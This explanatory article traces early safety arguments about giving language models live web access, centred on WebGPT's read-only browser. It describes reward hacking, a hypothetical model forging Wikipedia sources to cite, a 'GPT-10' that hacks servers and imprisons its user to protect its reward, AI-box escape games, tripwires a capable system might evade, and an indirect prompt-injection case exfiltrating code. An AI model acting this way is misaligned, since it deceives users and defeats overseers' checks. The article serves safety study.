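# Early safety arguments about giving language models live internet access

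## What live internet access means for a language model

A language model with live internet access can fetch web pages as they are now, rather than stored copies. This is now a common feature of chatbots and coding assistants, but it was rare in 2021, when *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a model that OpenAI had trained to search and read the web. The paper briefly argued that such access could be dangerous, but that the danger was small in this case. Other researchers disputed that argument, and it came up again in 2023, when OpenAI connected its chatbot ChatGPT to the web. Much of the disagreement is about technical details, such as which requests a model can send and whether it is still in training when it sends them.

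### How a program that writes text can browse

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It answers a question by producing one fragment of a word at a time. This process does not open a network connection, and any facts the model can supply come from text its developers collected before training ended.

To browse, a language model needs a second program, ordinary software that sits between the model and the network. The developers define a small set of written commands, and the software looks for them in the model's output. Suppose someone asks how high a river rose last week. The software puts the question into the model's prompt, which is the text the model continues. The model writes a line such as "Search: river level last week". The software sends the query to a search engine and puts the results in the next prompt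 as plain text. The model can then write a command to open the second result. The software fetches the page, strips out the layout and adds the text to the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model writes its answer.

The model produces text and never accesses the network directly. Its developers decide in advance which text will have any effect. Nakano and colleagues explain that WebGPT's software ignored anything that was not a valid command. OpenAI's 2026 developer documentation, *Web search*, describes the same arrangement. The more capable models can take three actions (search, open a page, and find a phrase within a page), and the model's output determines whether a search happens at all.

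This design is useful for safety because the set of commands is a complete list of what the model can do directly to the outside world. Developers can read, debate and shorten the list, but they can't tell from it what a command will trigger on someone else's server.

### Levels of access

People use "internet access" for arrangements that let a model do very different things. This section describes them in order, from the least access to the most.

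At the bottom is a **fixed document collection**. The developers gather documents, store them on their own machines and let the model consult them. Nakano and colleagues mention two systems of this kind from 2020, REALM and RAG. Such systems commonly turn the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and pick passages by how well the lists match:

p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query))

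The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so a passage whose numbers line up with the query's is more likely to be selected. No request leaves the developers' machines. An offline copy of the web, meaning stored pages served to a model in place of the live internet, is a very large collection of the same sort. The agent version of OpenAI's *Web search* lets developers choose between a "live" mode and a "cached" mode that searches only saved pages. The main drawback of saved pages is that they go out of date. They also keep any falsehoods or traps they contained when they were saved.

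With **search results only**, the model writes queries and receives titles and extracts. It now sends text outside its own system, but only to the search company, which also determines what comes back.

When a model follows a link, the software requests the page from that site's server, so the model's requests can reach anyone who runs a website. The risk of leaking private data depends largely on whether the model can write its own web addresses or only choose among links it has already seen. The server's owner receives any text after the question mark in an address, and a model that writes its own addresses could put a user's private data there. For this reason, Anthropic restricts which addresses its model Claude can fetch. According to the company's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned, though Anthropic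 warns that some risk of leaks remains.

Read-only browsing stops at this point: the model can search, follow links and read, and has no forms, logins or purchases.

**Filling in forms** lets the model send text, such as a comment, booking or order, that a server may store, publish or act on. The category is a little blurred, since it also includes harmless forms such as search boxes.

**Acting while logged in** attaches a person's identity to what the model does. A website typically recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request, so the effect of a click can depend on whose account it appears to come from. *Manual:Edit token*, a documentation page for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, gives an example of the risk. If the server checked only cookies, an outside page could offer a link that deletes an image, and an administrator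 who followed it would delete the image without knowing. MediaWiki therefore also requires a token, a random string that shows the user meant to make the change. A model browsing inside someone's account has that person's permissions and is exposed to the same kind of trick.

**Running code with a network connection** is the broadest form of internet access. The model is not limited to a short list of commands, because it writes programs, and a program can send any request to any server. The limits have to come from outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers the company's coding agent Codex, internet access during a cloud task is off by default. A user who turns it on can restrict it to named websites and can also restrict the types of request. Restricting request types relies on the web's distinction between requests that read data and requests that write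 it.

### GET and POST

Browsers and servers exchange messages under a set of rules called HTTP, and every request starts with a word that gives its type. The two relevant types here are GET, which requests a page from a server, and POST, which submits data to it.

When a reader opens an encyclopedia article on volcanoes, the browser sends a GET request and the server returns the text. The article stays the same however many people read it. If a reader corrects the date of an eruption and saves the edit, the browser sends a POST request containing the new wording, and the server stores it and shows it to later readers. Wikipedia's software, MediaWiki, enforces this distinction by returning an error when a program tries to edit with GET, according to its instructions for programmers. To change a page, a program must log in, use GET to obtain a token, and send a POST request with the token,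 as listed in MediaWiki's *API:Move*. A model limited to GET requests could obtain the token but could not log in or submit the change.

The rule behind this predates browsing models. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014), the standard in force when WebGPT appeared, defines a type of request as "safe" if its meaning is "essentially read-only". The sender of a safe request neither asks for nor expects any change on the server, and reasonable use of such requests should not cause harm, loss of property or unusual burden. The standard's list of safe methods includes GET but not POST. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), which replaced that standard, kept the definition unchanged.

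Fielding and Reschke distinguished "safe" request methods from others with automatic visitors in mind. Search engines run programs that follow every link they can find, and these programs need to be able to do so without breaking anything. A model that follows links is another such visitor to a server, so the convention supports read-only browsing, since people built the web on the assumption that machines would read it indiscriminately. The convention also explains the Codex setting, which permits GET and two other safe methods and blocks POST and the rest. But "safe" describes what the sender requests. The people who build websites have to follow the convention, and some of them build sites where a GET request does change something.

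### Train time and inference time

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. This period is called train time, and inference time is when people use the finished model.

Developers can give a model live web access during training, after release, or both. They might train it on stored pages and connect it to the live web only for users, or let it browse live in training and then release it without a browser. WebGPT had live access in both periods. If a released model does something harmful on a website, it does so once, and a user who is present may notice. In training, the model works through large numbers of practice tasks, mostly with nobody watching, and its weights are updated based on the results, so a harmful action that scores well becomes more likely on later tasks.

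How that feedback works depends on the training method. Developers of a browsing model can start with **imitation**. A model trained only on text has not learned the command format, so people first carry out the task in the same browser while the software records every command. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the command that a person produced in the same situation. The model learns roughly the behavior that people chose to demonstrate.

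Imitation alone seldom takes a model far beyond its demonstrators, and it does not aim directly at good answers. For that, developers need a measure of quality that they can apply thousands of times, and a common choice is a **reward model**, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. People look at pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the gap between two scores matches the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other. In the version that Nakano and colleagues used, the relation is

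P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A leads by one point, people would choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%.

In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the model attempts a task, the reward model scores the final answer, and training makes the choices that led to a high score more likely, including choices made many steps earlier, such as which link to open. Because no person needs to have demonstrated those choices, RL can produce a model that is better than its teachers, but it can also produce habits that no teacher had. Nakano and colleagues restrained the search for high scores, without ending it, by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model's output drifted away from that of the imitation-trained model.

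Rogero (2026) gives the standard account of **reward hacking** in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stands in for working code. Because such measures are incomplete, models learn strategies that score highly but that nobody intended. MIRI, the research institute that published the report, recounts how OpenAI models learned in training to mention creatures. Their outputs were then used to train new models, and several models ended up fixated on creatures. MIRI also reproduces figures from a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The rate of reward hacking was 80% under the original instructions, still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 70% with an explicit request not to reward hack, so telling a model to stop may do little once training has rewarded the behaviour.

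### Three dangers that people tend to run together

Live internet access poses at least three separate risks, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another. Arguments about web access often treat these as a single risk.

A model's actions have side effects, meaning changes outside the model, whether or not the task called for them. Through ordinary error, it might order the wrong item or overwrite a correct paragraph with a false one. The danger grows with the level of access. A model with a fixed document collection can directly change almost nothing, while a model that writes and runs networked code can do almost anything a programmer at the same keyboard could. Taking commands away is an effective remedy, but it also prevents any useful work the model would have done with them.

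A web page can manipulate a model that reads it. The developers' instructions, the user's question and the contents of the page all reach the model as text, and the model can mistake one for another. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a page or document for the model to follow. OpenAI's documentation for Codex gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix a reported bug. The bug report includes a short script and a request to run it, and the script sends part of the user's project to an attacker's server in a POST request. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that such attacks succeeded less often as 2025 went on, but OpenAI still lists them among its reasons for leaving Codex's internet access off. Read-only browsing limits what a hijacked model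 can do next, but it can't prevent the hijacking, because the model only has to read the instructions to be affected by them.

**Training rewards the model for exploiting the web.** This is reward hacking on the live internet, and it can happen without an attacker or a user mistake. Nakano and colleagues described a hypothetical model with access to web forms that edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source it can cite. If the model did this once by accident and the answer scored well, RL would probably reinforce the behavior. In a milder version, the model edits nothing. If its score depends on convincing references, it can learn to choose them over representative ones while sending only harmless GET requests. Unlike a single bad order or hijacked session, a habit learned this way is stored in the weights and remains wherever the model is used after training.

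## Arguments about confinement and side effects before 2021

People were debating whether to connect an AI system to the internet long before a language model could use a browser. Most of them had in mind a machine far more capable than any person, and the precaution they discussed most was boxing, or limiting what an AI system can reach or affect to reduce the harm it can do. In the 2010s machine-learning researchers came to related questions through a more ordinary problem, how a robot can learn a job without breaking things. The later argument over WebGPT borrowed from both groups.

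### Talking a way out of the box

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out to test a common proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate only by text with its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky thought that an AI much smarter than a person would persuade someone to release it. He invited people who could not imagine being persuaded to play a game in a private chat, where he played the AI and they played its gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI by any means, including dropping out of character. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay $10, or $20 in the second game.

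Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 AI-box games. He lost two of the three later ones, according to a wiki article, *AI-box experiment*. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can tell which arguments worked. He also adopted a policy of playing only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing. Michael Wiik, a reader of the mailing list where Yudkowsky announced the games, called the protocol ridiculous because the person playing the AI could lie. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and has to announce the release personally. That deals with cheating, but five secret games are still weak evidence of how often people would give in.

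Under one of the rules, the AI player did not win merely by obtaining something that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky's examples included "input-only access" to an internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests. He put "input-only" in quotation marks and assumed, nineteen years before WebGPT, that such a connection was a way out. The word "arbitrary" is important, though, because a program that can only follow links has far fewer options than one that writes its own web addresses.

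### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined a very strict form of boxing, the "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. The paper argued that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous, because people act on its answers. A sufficiently skilled oracle could feign benevolence, or give advice that eventually leads to its own release. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that even an oracle that does not aim to escape might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

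Bostrom's book places oracles within a scheme that separates motivation selection, which shapes what an AI system aims at, from capability control, which limits what it can do. Boxing is a form of capability control. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 journal article, summarises it as physical or informational containment that limits the sensors through which the system takes in information and the actuators through which it acts. John Danaher, who explained the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, attributed the danger to the combination of high intelligence, the right information and many ways of acting. A live browser weakens this containment in both directions, since pages come in and requests go out. Making the browser read-only restricts the requests but leaves the incoming information almost unchanged.

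Another kind of capability control is the tripwire. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, the operators secretly check whether the system has passed a set limit, and switch it off if it has. They can monitor its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing. They can also plant temptations, called "honey pots", that would lead a badly motivated system to reveal itself. For a browsing model, a honey pot might be a fake login page with a password in plain sight.

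Elektor's *Can We Control Superior Artificial Intelligence?* lists the usual objections to confinement and tripwires. A system might hack its way out of its box, or compromise the people who have to communicate with it. Tripwires require designers to foresee every suspicious behaviour, and a clever enough system might find and disable them. Bostrom accepted much of this. In 2015 remarks reported in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us*, he said that withholding internet access could be useful early in development, but that nobody should expect to keep a superintelligence locked up "even for a short time". Others doubted that control would be so hard. Grace quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simply cutting the power.

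These objections assume a system that can plan against its operators. A system that only makes mistakes is easier to confine, because the restrictions have to prevent accidents but not deliberate attempts to get around them. The same restriction can therefore be adequate for one model and useless for a later one, so anyone relying on it needs to know roughly how capable the model is. The WebGPT team had to make that kind of judgement, and their paper cites Bostrom and a novel by Max Harms on the risks of more capable systems.

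### The vase and the live web

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, discusses accidents without invoking superintelligence. It defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect.

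One general remedy is to penalise change itself. In its simplest form, the agent's score becomes

task reward − λ · d(current state, starting state)

where d measures how far apart two states of the world are and λ sets how much that distance counts. Amodei and colleagues call this very naive, because the agent would resist every change, including changes that other people make. On the web, it would have a reason to stop strangers from correcting encyclopedia articles. A better version compares the current state with the state the world would have reached if the agent had stayed passive. But passivity is hard to define (a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do a lot of damage), and on the live internet nobody can observe what would have happened without the agent.

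Amodei and colleagues' suggestion of penalising *influence* comes closer to what designers of read-only browsers do. We might prefer that a robot never carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. Removing forms and logins from a browser is a similar precaution, though a crude one. Measuring influence is harder. Amodei and colleagues considered a quantity called empowerment, roughly the most information that an agent's possible actions could carry about its future state. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. A short list of browser commands can likewise understate how much influence an agent has.

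Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking usually has general causes, not just careless design. The designer often cannot observe the real goal and has to reward a substitute, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. A learned reward may also give absurdly high scores to some unusual inputs. And because the reward is always computed by some physical system, an agent with enough reach could interfere with it. The Wikipedia edit described in the WebGPT paper resembles this interference, because the model would alter the evidence people use to judge its answer. Amodei and colleagues suggested tripwires here too, planting weaknesses that stop the agent if it exploits one. They added that a capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

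### Trial and error where nothing resets

An RL agent has to explore, trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they do. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some fraction of the time, regardless of danger. In an Atari game the agent might lose some points, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. More elaborate exploration can be worse than random moves, because the agent may stick to a bad plan for a long time.

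The length of training adds to the risk. If each exploratory action has a chance p of doing something irreversible, the chance of at least one such event in n independent actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action independently has a one in ten thousand chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after ten thousand actions and above 99% after fifty thousand. In a simulator these failures are useful because the agent receives its penalty, the world resets, and training makes the action less likely. Outside a simulator the penalty comes after the damage, and the agent may need several failures before its behaviour changes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a task from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds, in which the agent must get from one place to another without leaving its environment in an irreversible state.

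Several of the remedies that Amodei and colleagues reviewed have counterparts in browsing research. Developers can start from human demonstrations and limit how far the agent strays from them, which is roughly the purpose of WebGPT's imitation stage and its penalty for drift. They can let the agent explore freely in a region where even its worst action does limited harm, which is the reasoning behind a read-only browser. This works only if the region really is safe, and on the web that depends on how strangers built their sites. Developers can also have the agent practise in simulation. Asking a person to approve each risky action is less promising, since an agent may explore too often and too quickly for anyone to keep up.

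### Why tools tend to become agents

Amodei and colleagues observed that systems that only make recommendations usually have limited potential to cause harm. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already based a proposal on a similar idea. He distinguished a "tool", which calculates the action that would best serve a goal and reports it, from an "agent", which also carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore. Karnofsky argued that developers can get most of the benefit with far less danger if they can keep choosing an action separate from carrying it out.

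Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thought this arrangement would not last. One reason given in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is economic. A person who has to approve every step limits the speed of the whole process. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, and the incentive to remove the reviewer grows as the program improves.

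Gwern's other reason, which is more relevant to browsing, is that acting makes a system better at knowing things, because it can choose what to look at. An image classifier that searches the web for the pictures it most needs will learn more than one that receives a fixed set. Gwern also argues that an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. That condition matters a lot, because learning when to hold back is itself exploration, with all the risks just described.

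The engineer Eric Drexler disagreed with the prediction in a 2019 work that Gwern links to, expecting narrow tools to win out economically despite the advantages of agency. Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow the change. Gwern has turned out to be largely right about web access. WebGPT's task was to answer questions, which is what an oracle does, and its developers gave it a browser because looking things up produces better answers. The argument also implies that developers would go on to let models fill in forms and log in to sites, since the same pressure applies there.

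### World of Bits and the recorded web

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform for training agents to use websites with a keyboard and mouse, which gives them far more freedom than a short list of commands. Paid crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and demonstrated on real websites how to answer them. Software saved the browser's requests and the servers' replies, so an agent in training could receive the saved replies instead of contacting the live site. Shi and colleagues called the result a "reproducible offline approximation" of the website. Their stated concern was reproducibility, because live pages change and experiments run a month apart would not be the same test. Using saved replies also kept clumsy agents away from working websites.

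Untrained agents fail at web tasks nearly all the time. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, point out that when an agent books a flight or replies to an email, one mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions. If a task takes six steps with ten options at each, and only one sequence works, an agent choosing at random succeeds on average once in a million attempts. On a live airline site, some of the failures could be real bookings for the wrong day. Liu and colleagues used human demonstrations to restrict which actions the agent tried at each step, so that it succeeded sooner.

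A recording, however, contains replies only to requests that someone made during recording, so an agent that picks a date no crowdworker picked may ask for a page that isn't there. Prices stay fixed and seats never sell out. The agent also cannot learn how its actions affect other people, because nothing it does in the recording affects anyone. It could press "buy" thousands of times without charging anyone, then keep doing so on a live site where the charges are real. Amodei and colleagues had expected that some practice in the real world would always be necessary, since simulators cannot capture every complex situation. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it took its frontier training off the live internet in 2026.

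## WebGPT's read-only browser and its stated risks, December 2021

OpenAI trained WebGPT on the live web rather than on recorded pages. The model was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and its main task was to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Recorded pages would have suited this task badly, because nobody could predict which pages a model would look up for an open-ended question. Nakano and colleagues also wanted answers to be up to date. They gave the model a real search engine and real pages, but limited what it could do with them.

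### The browser

The model could issue ten commands.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search (query) | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing search service and shows the results |
| Clicked on link (number) | Opens the page that the link leads to |
| Find in page (text) | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote (text) | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scrolled down (1, 2 or 3) | Moves down the page |
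| Scrolled up (1, 2 or 3) | Moves up the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops browsing without an answer |

According to the team, the model interacted with the outside world only by searching and following links. It had no command for filling in a form, logging in or buying anything, and it could not enter a web address. It picked each link by the number shown in the page's text. The only text it wrote that left OpenAI's systems was its search queries, which went to Bing.

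WebGPT could open only pages it reached through a search result or an existing link, so its browser was much more limited than one that accepts any address. The browser marked links with unusual brackets, and the software replaced those brackets wherever they appeared in a page's own text so that ordinary words could not easily be made to look like a numbered link.

The model kept no memory from one step to the next, so the software wrote a new summary each time with the question, the passages saved so far, the past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. In one example, the question is how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The summary shows that the model has searched, opened an article, saved a quotation and gone back to the results, with 96 actions left. The team's evaluations allowed 100 actions, including invalid commands. After browsing, the model received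 only the question and its saved passages, and wrote its answer from those.

The software also hid parts of the web. It removed links to Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy answers from them, and it blocked any page that shared a run of ten words with the question or a known answer. Nakano and colleagues describe this second filter as a way to stop the model from "cheating", so they had evidently considered one kind of exploitation, in which the model looks up the known answer. The filter would not have stopped a model from citing a page it had altered, unless the new text repeated the question or the known answer.

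### Training and selection

Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the same browser. Each demonstration took around 15 minutes. They also made about 21,500 comparisons, each time reading two model-written answers with their references and marking which was better. The team trained GPT-3 models of three sizes to imitate the demonstrations, and trained reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons.

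The team then tried two ways to get answers that the reward model would score higher. The first, RL, changes the model's weights. In the second, rejection sampling or "best-of-n", the model answers the same question several times and the software keeps the highest-scoring answer. This doesn't change the weights, but it uses more computing power for each question.

Selecting the best of many answers improved results more than RL did. People preferred the largest RL-trained model's answers to those of its imitation-only counterpart 58% of the time. When the imitation-only model made 64 attempts and submitted the best, people preferred that answer to its single attempt 68% of the time. Adding RL to selection brought little further benefit, so Nakano and colleagues left RL out of the systems they evaluated as WebGPT. In the headline results, people preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to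 the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

The team suggested that using a reward model to select one of 64 answers worked well partly because the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then evaluate which visits were useful. But all 64 attempts take place on the live web. A single question could involve up to 6,400 commands, and any effect on other people's servers would remain after the software discarded the other 63 answers.

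The RL experiments also used the live browser, although the headline system did not use RL. The team limited browsing for efficiency. After each browsing session, the model wrote 15 more answers from the same saved passages, so only one training episode in 16 involved contact with the web.

### Why a forged source would score well

The paper discusses the risks of web access in three short paragraphs. Nakano and colleagues begin with the forged Wikipedia source, which would require a browser that can submit forms. They do not explain why the forged source would earn a high score, but the reason is clear from how they collected comparisons.

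Contractors judged whether each claim in an answer was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. They rated how trustworthy the references were but did not have to research the facts independently, which the team thought would be difficult and subjective. Each reference consisted of the page's title, its domain name and the extract the model had saved, so a false sentence added to a real Wikipedia article would look just like a true one. A volunteer could remove the sentence a minute after the model saved it without changing the extract or the score.

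WebGPT's references were meant to make the model easier to supervise, because checking whether a quoted passage supports a technical claim is much easier than checking whether the claim is true. This works only if the model cannot alter the passages. If it can also write to the web, the person checking the answer may be relying on evidence that the model produced.

Nakano and colleagues add that RL would probably reinforce the forgery even if no human demonstrator had ever done it. The model would not need to intend deception or understand why the answer scored well.

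The model would have to find the trick at least once. After imitating thousands of sessions that contain no edits, it might attempt one only very rarely. RL also tends to make a model's behaviour less varied, which the team noted hinders exploration. A forgery might never appear in a short training run, but it could appear early in a long one, leaving plenty of time to reinforce it.

### The forgery in numbers

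Some invented numbers show why selection and RL carry different risks. Suppose that the browser does include forms, and that one attempt in 10,000 forges a source. The chance that a set of 64 attempts contains at least one forgery is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^64 ≈ 0.0064

or about 0.6%. If people ask 10,000 questions, the model makes 640,000 attempts, and about 64 of them forge a source on Wikipedia.

The number of forged answers that reach users depends on how those answers score. If they score no better than honest answers, each has a one in 64 chance of selection, and about one user in 10,000 receives a forgery. If they always score highest, about 64 in 10,000 do. Wikipedia gets about 64 false edits in both cases, because discarding an answer does not undo the edit behind it.

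Selection does not make the model forge more often, so the next 10,000 questions would produce about the same number of edits. RL can increase the rate. As an invented example, if each round of training doubled the odds of a forgery, the model would forge a source in about 9% of attempts after ten rounds and about 96% after eighteen, the point at which OpenAI stopped RL on its largest model. A real trick could spread faster or die out.

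The penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model might not have prevented this. The team measured drift in nats, a unit for how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and its largest RL model had drifted by about 12 nats per session when training stopped. If a behaviour becomes more common, rising from a share p of sessions to a share q, the total drift must be at least

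q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A rise from 0.01% to 96% corresponds to about 8.7 nats of drift. A model could therefore have gone from almost never forging sources to nearly always forging them within the drift the team accepted. The actual drift presumably went into more ordinary changes, such as better-organised answers, but a limit on total change does not control which behaviours change.

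### Why the team called the risk "very low"

WebGPT could not fill in forms, so it could not have made these edits. Nakano and colleagues judged the risk of the model exploiting real-world side effects to be "very low", because it could only search Bing and follow existing links. They accepted that a capable enough system could get past this restriction, but thought WebGPT was far below that level.

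The restriction works well against the Wikipedia example, because Wikipedia's software rejects edits sent as GET requests. It is a less convincing safeguard for links in general. An unsubscribe link in a public mailing-list archive might still work for anyone who opens it, and a badly built site might use an ordinary link to delete a record. WebGPT could not log in, which would have protected most things that belong to a particular account but would not have prevented these two actions.

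However, RL would probably not have reinforced such clicks. It reinforces a side effect only when that side effect accompanies better-scoring answers, and removing a stranger from a mailing list would not improve an explanation of magnets. The "very low" rating concerns this kind of exploitation. The team gave no estimate of the risk that a model would open a harmful link by accident.

In its blog post about WebGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's searches and clicks "can have side-effects" but wrote that, judging from its experience with GPT-3, the model did not appear to be anywhere near capable enough to exploit these effects dangerously. The paper's argument is somewhat different. It treats the list of commands as the main protection and the model's weakness as the reason to think that protection will hold. In the post, the commands already allow some side effects, and safety depends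 mainly on the model being unable to exploit them.

The safety argument based on GPT-3's limited abilities is more realistic than the one based on the browser's limited commands, but it is also less durable. A developer can keep the same ten commands for years, whereas a judgement about what GPT-3 can do is weak evidence about its successors. OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that the risks increase with capability and that it was working on internal safeguards, which it did not describe.

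The post also treated web access during training as a new risk, separate from deployment risks such as users trusting a wrong answer because it has citations. *OpenAI*, an article in the technology publication The Decoder, reported that the current model could not abuse its limited access and that better models would be riskier, but left out the side effects of links and the risk of web access during training.

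### How a more capable model might get further

Privilege escalation means gaining more access to a computer system than its owners granted. Nakano and colleagues do not explain how a model with a text browser might do this, and their only citation for it is *Crystal Society*, a science-fiction novel by Max Harms. In *Review of 'Crystal Society' on 'Goodreads'*, shurain describes the protagonist as an artificial intelligence that helps to control a robot and wants all humans to adore it. The citation has some relevance because Harms also researches AI alignment at MIRI, according to AbeBooks' *Max Harms*. But a novel can only illustrate a possibility, and readers of the paper cannot learn from it how capable a model would have to be.

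One plausible route is through the software around the model. That software passed the model's queries to a search service and ran conversion programs on web pages and PDFs from sites OpenAI did not control. A flaw in one of these programs might allow a carefully written command, or a carefully chosen page, to do something the designers had ruled out. The model would have to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it through a narrow text interface. The paper credits two people with computer security support, so the team gave security some attention, but the paper reports no attempt to break out of the browser.

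Jacob Hilton, one of the paper's lead authors, later described a more extreme case in an interview included in *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an introduction for general readers by the science writer Chris Patrick. He imagines a superintelligent "GPT-10" that training has accidentally taught to trick people. It edits Wikipedia and cites the edited page. When the user notices and prevents the edits, it hacks into Wikipedia's servers and changes the pages there. Hilton suggests that acquiring power might be its best way to keep tricking people in the longer term. In an example he calls contrived, it locks the user in prison to make sure it still gets its reward.

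The GPT-10 story assumes much more than the paper's Wikipedia example, in which a model repeats an action because training happened to reward it. GPT-10 looks for a new method when the old one stops working, which requires planning, and it ends up protecting its future rewards from human interference. A model could learn to forge sources without ever developing that aim, and the interview gives no evidence of how likely a model is to develop it.

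The example shows a weakness in fixing the problem one command at a time. Blocking the edit form removes one way to deceive the user, but the training still rewards answers that people find convincing. If the model is capable enough to find other ways to deceive, the developers have to anticipate each one or change what they reward. Blocking the form was probably enough for a model like WebGPT, which could barely use the means of deception it had.

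### The rising burden of proof

Nakano and colleagues wrote that as models become more capable, the burden of proof of safety for giving them web access should increase, "even at train time". On this view, a developer has to make the case that connecting a model is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

WebGPT's safety case was a few sentences long. It would be far too weak for a model that can find flaws in software, even with an identical browser, because the same evidence makes a weaker case as the model improves. A developer might still justify putting such a model online with stronger evidence, such as a thorough attempt to break the restrictions or close monitoring of every request.

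The words about train time mean that the risks also apply before a model is released. A model that browses the live web during training could affect websites, even if its developers regard that stage as private experimentation. Developers often test a model's safety shortly before release, and such a test might find harmful behavior, but too late for any websites the model had already affected.

The rule is vague, however. The team did not say at what level of capability the standard should rise, what would count as proof, or who should assess it. A company that wanted to proceed could accept the rule and then conclude that its own evidence was sufficient. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) was somewhat more specific. It drew a "bright line" at training models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Answering questions does not require them, so WebGPT did not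 cross that line.

The paper's one concrete suggestion is tripwire tests, which could help catch exploitative behaviour early. These resemble the honey pots Bostrom had discussed, but Nakano and colleagues did not provide a design. For their Wikipedia example, a developer could give the model a private copy of the encyclopedia with a working edit form, then count how often it altered an article before citing it. This would reveal the behaviour without exposing the real site to edits. The developer would have to repeat the test during training, because a model that never forged a source at the start might do so often after several rounds of RL.

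### What the team measured

Nakano and colleagues did not report running any such test. Their appendices cover the browser, the data, the training settings and further evaluations of accuracy and bias, but do not measure how often a model tried to exploit a side effect. In a survey, they asked their contractors whether they had found any shortcuts for doing the task more quickly, but the paper contains no comparable check for shortcuts that models found on the web. The "very low" rating was a judgement based on the browser's design and the team's impression of what GPT-3 could do.

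Other results make that judgement believable. The largest model answered 75% of the questions truthfully on TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions, but only 54% of its answers were both true and informative. Asked about making a wish in a dream, it wrote that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought. This model seems unlikely to have been close to breaking into a web server, though a general knowledge test is a poor measure of hacking ability.

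The experiments also gave some support to the concern about RL. The team used a second reward model, trained on separate data, to estimate how much people would like an answer. Its scores predicted human preferences well as long as RL was not involved. The team warned that the original reward model was easy to "overoptimize", especially with RL, meaning that training can keep raising the score after the answers have stopped getting better. This happened without the model filling in forms or forging pages, which suggests that a model with more ways to influence its score would have had some pressure to use them.

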